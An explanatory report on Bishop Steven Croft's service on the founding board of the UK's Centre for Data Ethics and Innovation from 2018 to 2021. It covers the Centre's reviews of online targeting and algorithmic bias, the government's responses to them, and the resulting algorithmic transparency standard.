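# Steven Croft on the founding board of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

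## The Centre's remit and Croft's appointment to its board

Steven Croft was Bishop of Oxford from 2016 to 2026 and, as a senior Church of England bishop, had a seat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. From November 2018 to May 2021 he also sat on the founding board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the government had set up to advise it on the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). He was the only cleric among the board's twelve members, including its chair, Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data firm.

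The Centre was an advisory body inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). It could investigate, publish and recommend, but had no power to make rules, fine anyone or give orders to companies.

### What the Centre was for

The government promised the Centre in 2017 and consulted on its design in the summer of 2018. More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. The official answer to them, the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), came out on 20 November 2018 with the terms of reference as an annex. The Centre had three jobs:

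- Look for gaps. It would review the existing rules, watch for new technologies and ask regulators, companies and the public for their views.
- Set out good practice, for example by coordinating standards and codes of conduct, or by finding ethical ways to share data.
- Advise ministers on changes to policy and law, and give regulators expert help.

Most respondents agreed that the Centre should not become a regulator itself. Many regulators already existed, and several people worried about adding another body.

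They agreed less about how the Centre should balance ethics and innovation. Some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics and neglected innovation, while charities and academics feared that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. The government replied that the two aims support each other, because clear ethical guidelines give companies the confidence to try new things. It conceded that the Centre should watch for conflicts of interest, particularly over data sharing. This didn't really settle the matter, because the terms of reference required the Centre to give independent and impartial advice while also considering the UK's attractiveness to investors.

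In its two-year strategy, CDEI (2019) described itself as an "Expert Committee", a group of outside advisers attached to a government department, with no separate legal identity. DCMS civil servants staffed it, and the chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State. The government said it would later put the Centre on a statutory footing through an Act of Parliament.

The Centre also had no power to demand information. In June 2019 staff showed the board a draft paper on smart speakers. According to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2019), the discussion touched on facts that only the manufacturers could supply, and on whether the paper might help make the case for such powers.

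The government committed to responding to the Centre's substantive recommendations within six months. The board thought this slow. In the CDEI minutes of 31 January 2019, members compared it with the three months they understood select committees to wait, and asked staff to raise the point with DCMS.

The 2018 Budget had already fixed the first two pieces of work, a review of online targeting and a review of bias in algorithms.

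### From a Lords committee to the board

In its announcement of the board, the government described Croft as Bishop of Oxford and a member of the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. His committee membership probably explains the choice better than his position as bishop. The committee had 13 members, received 223 pieces of written evidence and questioned 57 witnesses in late 2017. It published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018.

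The report contained five principles for an AI code. Croft (2018), in *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, went through them one by one and added comments of his own:

1. AI should serve the common good. Croft thought it too important to leave to multinationals working for their shareholders.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair. He imagined a call from the bank that might come from a person or a machine, and a job applicant who never learns that a computer judged them on faulty data.
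3. AI should not erode the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the political use of Facebook data, had broken the week after the committee agreed its text.
4. Everyone has a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI. Croft saw no other way to counter the disruption to jobs.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. He called the UK's position on autonomous weapons ambiguous at best.

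The committee offered these as a starting point for the Centre, which the government had announced but whose board it had not yet appointed. Croft had high hopes for the Centre. He thought an ethical framework would most likely come from Europe, and above all from the UK. He did not expect one from China or from Silicon Valley, which in his view wanted as little regulation as possible.

The Lords debated the report seven months later, on 19 November 2018. Croft told the House that conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) had at first kept him awake at night. He now thought those risks were a generation away, "and probably more". The evidence to the committee had shifted his attention to what companies and campaigns were already doing. His stock image for AI had changed from the robot in *The Terminator* to the supermarket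 loyalty card, "silently collecting data" that others then sold on and used covertly.

On jobs, Croft cited his former diocese of Sheffield, where the new employers in the old coalfields were warehouses and call centres. He repeated another peer's forecast that a massive proportion of that work would go within ten years. On politics, he said that advertisers were already using AI to aim messages at small groups of voters.

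Croft gave the new Centre his full support in the speech. He said the committee's witnesses had asked for a stronger role for government and civil society, "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice". That is close to a summary of the terms of reference of the Centre he was about to join, which could benchmark but not regulate. It is milder than his April article, where he wrote that later generations of AI developers, if not the first, would need regulation and monitoring, but he may only have been reporting the witnesses' views.

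Croft did not mention that he was about to join the Centre's board. The UK government announced the appointment the next day, Tuesday 20 November, in *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. (A note under the online text of Croft's speech mistakenly gives the date as 18 November.) DCMS had run an open competition over the summer, and the Secretary of State, Jeremy Wright, appointed eleven people to join Taylor for two years from 26 November 2018.

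Three of the board members worked in data or software companies: Edwina Dunn of StarCount, Richard Sargeant of ASI Data Science and Kriti Sharma of Sage. The academics were Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information; Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge; Robert Winston, the fertility scientist; and Susan Liautaud, who taught public policy at Stanford. Patricia Hodgson had chaired the communications regulator Ofcom, and Glenys Stacey, who started a few months late, had run the exams regulator Ofqual. Baroness Rock, like Croft, came from the Lords committee. Judging by the job titles, nobody came from a consumer group, a trade union or a digital rights campaign.

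CDEI first published board members' set time commitment and pay in October 2019, eleven months into the term. The board met eight times in 2019. Meetings could take four hours, with papers to read a week ahead, and members could also join steering groups for particular projects.

At the first meeting, on 10 December 2018, staff also presented rules on speaking in public. According to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes*, members could disagree freely in meetings but should all support the final decision. Members who planned to depart from the Centre's position when speaking in another capacity should first warn the chair or the secretariat. These rules constrained Croft, a bishop who had a blog and a seat in Parliament, so the lack of public criticism from him while he served is not strong evidence that he agreed with the Centre.

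### From principles to guidance

On 31 January 2019 the board decided that the Centre should adopt or adapt existing principles rather than write new ones. The committee's five principles did not become the Centre's code. The strategy that followed in March referred to "generally-accepted public values and principles", with examples including privacy, fairness, consent and transparency. A steering group of board members continued to work on the question. Croft may well have belonged to it, but the minutes do not list its members.

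According to the CDEI minutes of 18 July 2019, the group's members told the board that most people can agree on high-level principles. They said the challenge was to work out what a principle means in a specific setting and how to act on it.

Croft took up the same problem a week later, on 25 July, in an article on his blog, the Diocese of Oxford's *Data Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*. He called moving from principles to practical guidance for government and industry one of the key early questions for the Centre, and warned that principles "only take you so far". Given the timing, he seems to have been reporting the board's thinking more than a view only he held.

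The principles he recommended to his readers were those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Forty-two governments, the UK's among them, had adopted them that May, and the Centre had welcomed the move. In short form:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet, through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Its design should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards such as human intervention where necessary.
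3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge the outcome.
4. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifetimes, and somebody should keep assessing the risks.
5. The organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate a system should answer for its proper functioning.

The first three overlap a good deal with the Lords committee's list. The last two are more useful to an auditor or regulator than anything in the committee's code, because they cover who checks the system and who is responsible for it. But two of the committee's firmest commitments, the right to education and the refusal to give machines the power to hurt or deceive, have no direct equivalent here. Croft did not comment on the difference.

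Croft gave two reasons for having a bishop on the board. He thought he was there to represent wider civil society and the ethical tradition of the faith communities, which is plausible given the other members. His second reason was theological. He argued that questions about data and AI all lead back sooner or later to what it means to be fully human, and that he belonged to a faith that "dares to believe that God became a human person in Jesus Christ". Christians had been thinking about that question for two thousand years. He did not explain how this would change the Centre's advice on subjects it was then studying, such as insurance and predictive policing.

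*Research, Engagement, and Parliamentary Assistant to the Bishop of Oxford* describes a $187,764 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to support Croft as a member of the Centre's board from April 2019 to March 2022. The grant paid for a senior researcher, Simon Cross, a former airline pilot with an Oxford doctorate in science and religion, who started in May 2019. Cross spent half of each week in Oxford and half in Westminster with the Church of England's parliamentary staff, and he also worked on climate change and Croft's other business in the Lords. The foundation called Croft's seat "a key position for influencing the global development" of AI ethics, which seems to overstate the influence of one vote in twelve on a committee that could only advise.

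### How long Croft served

The two-year term was due to end in November 2020. In May 2020, according to the CDEI minutes, Taylor reminded members that their terms were nearly over and arranged end-of-term reviews. In September the executive director, Ollie Buckley, still expected the terms to end in November. But the board met on 26 November 2020, exactly two years after the start date, and the minutes record no farewells. On 27 January 2021 Buckley reminded members that their terms would end in May.

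The terms were extended by about six months, but the minutes contain neither the decision nor a reason for it. At the time, DCMS had consultants working out what the Centre should become, and it may have been easier to keep the old board until they finished.

The founding board held its eighteenth and last meeting on 20 May 2021, which Taylor closed by thanking members for their support during his tenure. Croft therefore served for two and a half years, or nearly three counting to September 2021, when the government announced a new board.

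CDEI minutes record Croft as present at sixteen of eighteen meetings. He attended on 10 December 2018; 31 January, 6 March, 17 April, 12 June, 18 July, 12 September and 12 December 2019; 23 January, 19 March, 30 April, 27 May, 24 September and 26 November 2020; and 27 January and 20 May 2021. His attendance at the other two, the eighth in October 2019 and the fourteenth in the summer of 2020, is unconfirmed. Only Taylor and Hodgson were also present at all sixteen.

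The minutes show little about Croft beyond his attendance. They mostly give the views of "the Board" or "members", and none of the sixteen sets attributes a remark to him. The initials "SC" are ambiguous, because Croft shared them with Sam Cannicott, a member of the Centre's staff.

The new advisory board came with a change of role. In the ministerial statement of 10 September, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, Whittingdale (2021) thanked several existing members for agreeing to stay on. According to the CDEI minutes, four of them attended the new board's first meeting on 27 October 2021: Dunn (as interim chair), Rock, Sargeant and Weller. Croft was not on the new board.

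## The review of online targeting

The review of online targeting led to the founding board's first formal recommendations to government. Online targeting means using data about people to decide which adverts, posts or products each of them sees online.

### How targeting works

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Online targeting* (2020), the review's final report, gives the example of someone who watches a cookery video about Thai red curry.

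1. The site records what they watched and clicked on. It may also know their age, location and device, and it can learn more from tracking code in other companies' apps. Research that the Centre cited found a Google tracker in 88% of Android apps.
2. From this data the site infers a profile. Its software has turned the features of each video into numbers, which put red curry close to green curry, and it compares the viewer with other people who behaved in similar ways. It might guess that this person would like green curry next.
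3. The site ranks its videos by how likely this person is to respond, and green curry goes near the top. It can also sell advertisers the chance to reach people with that profile. On many other websites an automatic auction takes place as the page loads, and a maker of rice cookers, say, bids for the advertising space according to what it knows about the visitor.
4. The person clicks or doesn't. Either way the site has new data for its next prediction.

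The software links content by what people view, without understanding what it is about. If enough people went from green curry to videos of funny cats, it would connect the two. That is harmless, but the same process can give a distressed teenager one self-harm video after another, and the software can't distinguish harmful content from harmless content unless somebody has labelled it.

Recommendations and adverts also reinforce each other, because people who stay longer see more adverts and generate more data. By the platforms' own figures, recommendations accounted for 70% of views on YouTube and 35% of purchases on Amazon.

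### How the Centre gathered its evidence

By July 2019, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its *Interim report* (2019), staff had spoken to more than 80 organisations. They also issued a call for evidence and later reviewed the powers of eight regulators. David Beer, a professor at York, led a literature review. In *The promise and perils of online targeting*, Beer (2019) pointed out that marketers had always tried to reach particular audiences, but could now collect and use more data.

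The replies to the call for evidence raised different concerns. Privacy International (2019), a campaign group, wanted the Centre to treat privacy as a fundamental right. An academic submission, *The potential harms of online targeting*, said that the harms were still unclear despite a year of growing attention.

The board discussed targeting several times. In June 2019, according to the CDEI minutes, members wanted staff to consider how far data protection law could be relied on to govern it. In September they heard that even technically literate members of the public understood little about it. As on other subjects, the minutes attribute no comments to Croft, though those for January 2020 credit Patricia Hodgson with a comment on the need to present the review clearly and simply to the media and the public.

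The polling company Ipsos MORI carried out the public research. Its report, *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020), describes workshops with 147 people aged 16 and over in seven places across Great Britain in June and July 2019. Of these, 87 were in mixed groups in London, Tamworth and Cardiff, which met for two full days. The other 60 met for two evenings, in separate groups of young people, people in financial difficulty, people from ethnic minorities and people with experience of mental health problems. Few participants knew much about the subject at the start, so they heard from experts and worked through case studies.

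An online survey followed in December 2019 and January 2020, in two waves of about 2,200 adults aged 16 to 75. Opinions depended heavily on who was doing the targeting. These are the shares who found it very or fairly acceptable to use information about people to choose who sees an advert:

| Advertiser and purpose | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| The NHS, encouraging people to get a flu jab | 82% |
| A recruitment company, looking for people with the right skills | 74% |
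| A clothes company, looking for likely buyers | 62% |
| A political party, getting its own supporters to vote | 40% |
| A political party, persuading undecided voters | 35% |
| A gambling company, looking for people who want to bet | 19% |

Only 36% of respondents felt they had meaningful control over what online services recommended to them. Most (61%) preferred to have an independent regulator oversee targeting, while 17% preferred to leave oversight mostly to industry.

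Support for a regulator was weaker than the 61% suggests, because about half of that group agreed only "a little more" with that option. The alternative, that regulators would "have to trust that industry are doing enough", was worded unattractively, but respondents were also warned that a regulator would mean a greater burden on organisations.

The Centre was slightly imprecise in reporting two other results. It reported that 68% of people thought public services should use personal data to target their services and advice, but 49% had chosen an answer that also called for stricter rules and more individual control. It also reported that 40% thought targeted political adverts had a negative effect on people's voting intentions, when the question was about the effect on general elections.

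### What the Centre recommended

The final report was due in December 2019 and came out on 4 February 2020. In the interim report, the Centre was considering limits on how narrowly advertisers could target people and on what companies could infer about them. The Centre later dropped these ideas and proposed no specific restrictions on targeting. It wanted platforms to be accountable for what their systems did.

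The government was already planning the online harms regulator it had proposed in a 2019 White Paper. The Centre wanted this regulator to oversee targeting as well, including targeted advertising. Under a new code of practice, platforms would have to assess the risks of their systems, document their decisions and explain them. The regulator would be able to demand information and give independent experts access to a platform's data to check compliance.

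The Centre didn't think the existing regulators could oversee online targeting adequately. Data protection law relies heavily on consent, and people can't give meaningful consent to something they don't understand. They might also be happy with each recommendation and still be harmed over time. More competition could make platforms safer, but it could also make them try even harder to capture attention. A regulator couldn't rely on complaints either. In the Ipsos MORI survey, 28% of people had seen a misleading, harmful or offensive online advert in the past year, and 62% of those had not raised it with anyone.

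The most serious objection concerns freedom of expression, since a regulator that sets standards for recommendations gains some influence over what people read. Workshop participants also worried about this, and many of them first wanted to ban "problematic" content but became less keen on the idea as they discussed it. The Centre replied that the code would cover systems, not individual posts, and that the regulator would have a legal duty to protect free expression and privacy. These safeguards may only partly meet the objection, because the easiest way for a platform to look safe is to rank lawful but controversial material lower.

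In July 2019 the Centre started from the position that law should be tightened only where there was clear evidence that markets or regulators were failing, but in February 2020 it conceded that there was little empirical evidence of harm beyond anecdote, and that studies of "filter bubbles" (feeds that narrow what a person sees) conflicted. It argued that a lack of evidence didn't show a lack of harm, because the platforms held most of the relevant data. That is fair, but it is a better argument for opening up the data than for a whole code of practice.

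The Centre wanted the regulator to be able to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to data for work of real public importance, such as studying the link between social media and mental health. Facebook had voluntarily agreed in 2018 to share data with academics through a partnership called Social Science One, but then failed to provide essential parts of the data, citing privacy concerns that the researchers disputed.

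Privacy is a real difficulty here, whatever Facebook's motives were. Cambridge Analytica's data had come from an academic's app. The Centre proposed that an independent body should decide on each request for data, that only researchers at recognised academic institutions should qualify, and that the most sensitive data should stay on specific computers in secure rooms. This looks workable, since the Office for National Statistics already ran a similar scheme, but it would exclude journalists and campaign groups.

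Platforms would have to keep public archives of three kinds of advert: political adverts; adverts for jobs, credit and housing; and adverts for age-restricted products such as alcohol. For each political advert, the archive would also show who paid for it, how much they paid, whom they meant to reach and who saw it. The archives were meant to let opponents and journalists challenge claims they might otherwise never see, and to let people find out about job adverts that a platform hadn't shown them.

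Checking job adverts for discrimination takes data on race, religion and so on, which platforms would have to collect or guess. The Centre didn't want to encourage that, so it limited the archive to characteristics that platforms routinely collect, such as age and sex. This protects privacy but makes the archive much less useful for detecting discrimination. One of the Centre's own examples of discrimination came from research in which Asian men were more likely to see adverts for taxi-driving jobs, and an archive of age and sex would not have revealed it.

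The Centre also backed clearer user controls and "data intermediaries", organisations that would manage people's data across many services on their behalf. It admitted that attempts to set up such intermediaries had met with limited success.

### Croft's question in the Lords

In September 2020 Croft raised online harms in Parliament, drawing on another of the Centre's projects, the AI Barometer, a survey of the main risks and opportunities of AI in several sectors. According to the CDEI minutes of July 2019, staff planned for panels from industry, government, regulators, universities and consumer groups to answer online surveys and meet in workshops. They hoped to publish that year, but the Barometer came out on 18 June 2020, during the pandemic.

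On 9 September Croft asked what assessment the government had made, following the Barometer, of the benefits and risks of using AI to address the effects of COVID-19. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about ethics in technology* (2020) records the exchange. Baroness Barran, a DCMS minister, mentioned educational technology and the search for new drugs. Croft then declared his seat on the Centre's board and asked her to affirm that innovation needed a continued emphasis on ethics and good governance. He also asked whether the "long-delayed" response to the government's online harms consultation would appear that month. Barran said it would come "shortly", and the government published the full response in December.

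The government was also late in replying to the targeting review. It had promised a reply within six months, a deadline that passed in early August, but Croft didn't raise this in the exchange. He may have been right to focus on the online harms law instead, since the Centre's main recommendations depended on it going ahead.

### What the government did

The UK government replied to the Centre on 5 July 2021, seventeen months after the report and about six weeks after the founding board's last meeting. Its reply, *Appendix B* (2021), was attached to a letter from the Secretary of State to Roger Taylor. By then ministers had published a draft Online Safety Bill, which became the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

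| The Centre's proposal | Government reply, 2021 | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator for recommendation systems | Accepted; Ofcom would do it | The 2023 Act makes platforms assess how their algorithms affect users' exposure to illegal content and content harmful to children |
| Protection for free expression and privacy | Accepted | Platforms must have regard to both |
| The same rules for advertising | Left to a separate programme | The 2023 Act covers fraudulent adverts on the largest services, and little other advertising |
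| Compulsory access for researchers | Ofcom would study the question first | The 2023 Act requires that study |
| Public archives of adverts | Welcomed the platforms' voluntary archives | Not in the 2023 Act |
| Labels on online electoral adverts | Accepted, in separate legislation | The Elections Act 2022 requires the promoter's name and address, but no details of the targeting |

The government said the draft Bill and its response on online harms had addressed "a significant number" of the Centre's recommendations. This was true, but the government had proposed the regulator in its White Paper before the Centre published anything on targeting. The Centre wanted to add advertising, archives and researcher access to that plan, but ministers mostly put these off or left them to the platforms.

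The Act gave Ofcom strong powers to demand information, commission reports from outside experts and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global turnover, whichever is higher. But before the draft became law, ministers dropped the duties on the largest platforms over legal content that may harm adults. The remaining rules on recommendations mostly cover illegal content and children. Since July 2025 Ofcom has used its codes to call on platforms whose recommendation systems pose a risk to children to keep harmful material out of their feeds. The Act does little for an adult whose feed fills up with lawful conspiracy videos, one of the Centre's main worries.

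The Act is still the main UK law on recommendation systems in 2026. The later Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring platforms to share data for research into online safety, which is close to what the Centre asked for in 2020. The 2025 Act gives researchers no right to the data until a minister makes those regulations.

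## The review of algorithmic bias and the start of work on AI assurance

The Centre's second major review was about algorithmic bias, meaning unfair differences in how computer-aided decisions treat people or groups. It dealt with decisions like who gets a loan or a job interview, which are each bigger than a single decision in online targeting, such as which advert to show.

### How bias gets into a decision

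Suppose a bank wants software to help it assess loan applications. It collects records of past applications, including whether the customers repaid. A learning algorithm finds patterns in the records and builds a model that scores new applicants. A member of staff may make the final decision, or the bank may leave it to the software. CDEI's final report, *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), lists several points where bias can enter this process.

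One source of bias is past data. If a company has mostly employed men, a model trained on its staff records may learn to favour men. The data may also represent some groups poorly, which was the main reason some facial recognition systems made more mistakes with some ethnic groups.

Removing race or sex from a dataset often doesn't prevent bias, because other data can stand in for them. Postcodes, for example, correlate with race. An insurer may still have a good reason to use postcodes, and whether this is indirect discrimination depends on whether it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Removing race or sex also makes it harder to check for bias.

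Bias can also come from the choice of what a model predicts, which has to be measurable and may not be what anyone cares about. A court wants to know who will reoffend, but the records only show who got caught. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the model will exaggerate that group's risk. If the police then use such predictions to decide where to patrol, they make more arrests in the same places, and the new data seems to confirm the old.

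Human decisions can be just as biased as algorithmic ones, and harder to check. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because its program for choosing interviewees was biased against women and people with non-European names. The program had copied the school's human selectors, matching their decisions 90–95% of the time. Even so, the school admitted a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools. The Centre thought that probably nobody would have demonstrated the selectors' bias without the program.

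### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect data, someone has to decide what "fair" means. In an invented example, two groups of 100 people each apply to an employer. Group A has 50 qualified people and group B has only 30, and the employer can tell exactly who is qualified.

| | Select exactly the qualified | Select 40% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50 | 40 |
| Selected from group B | 30 | 40 |
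| Qualified people rejected | 0 | 10, all in group A |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0 | 10, all in group B |

The first rule satisfies a measure called equalised odds, because qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and so do unqualified people. It fails demographic parity, which requires the same selection rate for each group, because the rates are 50% and 30%. The second rule satisfies demographic parity but fails equalised odds, because a qualified person has an 80% chance of selection in group A and a 100% chance in group B.

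Choosing a different common rate doesn't solve the problem. Any rate from 30% to 50% produces 20 wrong decisions in total. At 30% the employer rejects 20 qualified people from group A, and at 50% it hires 20 unqualified people from group B.

All this assumes that "qualified" is a fair measure. If the two groups are equally capable but the employer's test underrates group B, the unequal selection rates are a sign of bias, and correcting the test would make the process fairer and more accurate. If group B has had worse schooling, the test may be accurate and the gap still unjust. The employer's figures alone don't show which is true.

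The best-known real case is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a medium or high risk score. But a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, a property called calibration. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool that makes mistakes can't fully satisfy both calibration and equalised odds.

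In April 2019, the founding board discussed the need for a precise definition of fairness and the possibility that trade-offs would be necessary, according to the CDEI minutes. Croft was at the meeting.

### Croft's speech of 12 February 2020

Croft spoke about public-sector algorithms in the Lords eight days after the targeting report came out. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords AI committee, had asked what the government had done to assess the algorithms' implications. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020) gives the full speech.

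Croft declared his seat on the Centre's board and his membership of a data project at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. He said that almost everyone involved in the field saw an urgent need for "creative regulation" that would realise the benefits of AI while minimising the harm. He quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who had written that the work to manage technology had to speed up because technology would not slow down.

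Croft said there was little information on where public bodies were using algorithms, although the government was encouraging them to do so. He said some practice was exemplary, but some sectors, which he didn't name, had "the feel of the wild west about them: entrepreneurial, unregulated and unaccountable".

Croft argued that only an approach based on principles could keep such a wide range of uses consistent, and he wanted the Centre to refer to the OECD principles in every piece of work. The Centre had used them to identify ethical problems in the targeting review, and he expected it to use them throughout the bias review too.

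Croft didn't think the principles were enough on their own. Policing, social work and recruitment had their own ethical codes, and he wanted regulation in each sector to combine those codes with the five principles. The field was too wide for a single regulator, but the government couldn't leave it unregulated. He urged ministers to work with the Centre and others to clarify the principles, and to do more to hold public bodies and the government itself to account.

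He was now asking for regulation himself, whereas in his speech of November 2018 he had passed on the milder wishes of the Lords witnesses.

Baroness Barran replied for the government that its data ethics framework already included principles, and that officials were updating it for public servants who work with data. She ended by returning to Croft's remark about what it means to be human, saying that AI could enhance our humanity and need not erode it. She answered his request for principles better than his request for regulation.

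The principles mostly would not settle the example above. The second calls for respect for human rights and diversity and for "a fair and just society". An employer who selects all the qualified applicants and no one else can claim to meet it, and so can one who selects 40% of each group. The same principle mentions the rule of law, which narrows the choice because quotas based on characteristics such as race or sex are usually unlawful in the UK. But the Equality Act then settles the matter, and a country with different laws could sign up to the same principles and choose the other rule.

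The principles on transparency and accountability are more useful. Under them, the employer should disclose its rule, let rejected applicants challenge the result and take responsibility for that result, though the principles still don't help the employer choose the rule.

Croft's sector codes could do better, since the right answer probably depends on the job. Accepting ten unqualified people may be fine on a training course but would be dangerous in an operating theatre. Somebody still has to make that choice and write it into the code. Nine months later the Centre conceded that the OECD principles "only take us so far" with individual systems, almost the words Croft had used on his blog in 2019. His claim about consistency therefore looks too strong. Two police forces could adopt all five principles and still measure fairness in incompatible ways.

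### What the bias review found

The Centre published the final report on 27 November 2020, after the pandemic had delayed it. According to the CDEI minutes, the board, with Croft present, had congratulated the staff the day before. Roger Taylor, who also chaired the exams regulator Ofqual, had stepped back from changes to the final version because of that summer's dispute over A-level grades.

Trendall (2019) reported in *Government data ethics body to focus on bias and micro-targeting* that the Centre initially planned to look at human resources, criminal justice, policing, health and social care, and financial services. It ended up looking at recruitment, financial services, policing and local government.

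Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh University led a survey of the research for the review, and staff interviewed finance and recruitment companies. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, sent freedom of information requests to every police force in England and Wales and interviewed more than 60 people. The company Faculty compared technical methods for reducing bias, and Deltapoll surveyed the public.

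CDEI found that the four sectors were at very different stages. Banks had used data to score customers for decades. Recruiters were rapidly adopting new tools in a field where human bias was already well documented. In one British study, applicants from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60% more applications to get a positive response. Police forces had very few tools in operation. Councils were mostly just starting, and they also faced the problem that predictions can be especially unreliable for small minorities.

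The main finding was that there was clear evidence that algorithms can be biased, but much less on whether they are more or less biased than the people they replace. This was partly because many organisations didn't record the race or sex of the people they dealt with. Some wrongly believed that data protection law forbade it. The Centre wanted them to collect such data and use it to look for bias. The public seemed to agree, at least for recruitment. In a blog post published with the report, CDEI (2020) put net support for using data on ethnicity in this way at 59 percentage points.

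The report made 17 recommendations. The Centre saw no need yet for a new regulator or Act of Parliament. It wanted the government to explain how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, existing regulators to look for algorithmic discrimination, and public contracts to include minimum ethical standards for AI.

One of the review's three independent advisers welcomed many of its conclusions but argued in *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), a blog post from the Institute for the Future of Work, that the report "does not go far enough". The adviser's reason was that its terms of reference hinged on "bias", a word people mostly associate with individual prejudice. This is a good point, because if bad schools leave one group with fewer qualified people, an employer who selects all the qualified applicants and no one else shows no prejudice but still passes on the inequality. The Centre accepted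 that some unfairness can only be corrected outside the decision process, but most of its recommendations were about that process.

### From the review to the transparency standard

The recommendation with the clearest practical result dealt with the lack of information that Croft had complained about in February. CDEI wanted the government to make all public bodies publish information about algorithms that have a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. They would have to explain why they chose to use an algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the wider decision and what they had done to treat people fairly. The requirement would cover a tool that sorts people into high, medium and low risk, but not a chatbot that suggests a web page.

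Publishing every detail could help fraudsters avoid detection and expose suppliers' trade secrets. The Centre thought that public bodies could usually handle both problems by keeping the published details general, with a wider exemption for national security. It also warned that more information would not automatically produce more trust, and borrowed the philosopher Onora O'Neill's test that people should be able to find, understand, use and check the information.

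The government replied on 5 July 2021, just over a month after its six-month deadline. In DCMS's *Appendix A* (2021), it promised to develop and pilot transparency measures with the Centre's help, but didn't commit to making them compulsory. On equality law, it said the Equality and Human Rights Commission was preparing guidance for public bodies. In a later answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics equality* (2021), a minister said the government had no plans to amend the Equality Act for new technology and left the Act's interpretation to the courts.

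The first version of what is now the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard came out on 29 November 2021. It is essentially a form that public bodies fill in and publish. According to Hansard's *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021), the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office worked closely with the Centre on the design, and the two consulted members of the public.

The standard was voluntary at first, and hardly anyone used it. In February 2024 the government announced that it would require central departments to use the standard, according to the official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 59 records had been published by May 2025. Departments and other bodies had added 53 of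 these in the previous twelve months, so only six came from the first two and a half years.

*Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI website, puts the total at 125. By the end of 2025, government departments had also published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year, not counting the tools of their associated public bodies.

This is progress, and it suggests that the Centre was right to ask for an obligation. But the rule covers less of the public sector than the Centre wanted. The government only encourages councils and police forces to publish, though they were two of the four sectors in the review. The rule is broader in one way, because it includes any tool that deals directly with the public, such as a chatbot.

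The records vary a lot in importance. Government Digital Service's examples include a tool that automatically awards energy bill rebates, one that picks out garages for inspection, and the Met Office's weather supercomputer. Camden Council has published a record for software that identifies tenants falling behind on their rent. In March 2026, officials evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

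### From bias to AI assurance

Even when a public body publishes a record of an algorithm it uses, somebody still has to test whether the algorithm works properly. AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can judge whether to trust them. CDEI found that a few firms had started to offer such services, mostly for accuracy and data protection, but nothing comparable existed for discrimination.

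Organisations had legal reasons to want AI assurance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition, partly because the force hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased, although there was no evidence that it was. Under the Equality Act, if an organisation's results suggest discrimination, it has to prove that none took place.

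The Centre's model for outside testing was the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran many companies' facial recognition systems on the same set of images. In 2019 it found that many of them made far more errors with women and ethnic minorities. The most accurate systems were often among the least biased, so in this case at least, buyers didn't have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

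Taylor explained the connection between bias and assurance to the Lords on 14 October 2020, six weeks before the review came out. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) records the session, which followed up on the 2018 AI report. Croft and Baroness Rock, both members of Taylor's board, were among the questioners.

Taylor said that some law needed updating, above all for social media, but the bigger problem was that organisations didn't know how to apply existing laws. He gave the example of bias, which has so many definitions that an organisation "will definitely find" that its algorithm fails one of them. The organisation therefore has to choose a measure, be open about the choice and be confident that it is appropriate. The Centre's work on assurance was meant to give organisations a process for doing this. Taylor warned that assurance isn't a one-off test,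 because someone has to keep monitoring how a system behaves.

Carly Kind, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained that companies and public bodies were trying out new technologies on the public. She suggested a stronger measure, a check before release that would give each technology a regulatory "stamp of approval". Taylor emphasised governance inside organisations, where he said most of it takes place. His approach is cheaper and easier to adapt to different uses, but it depends much more on organisations being willing to look for problems.

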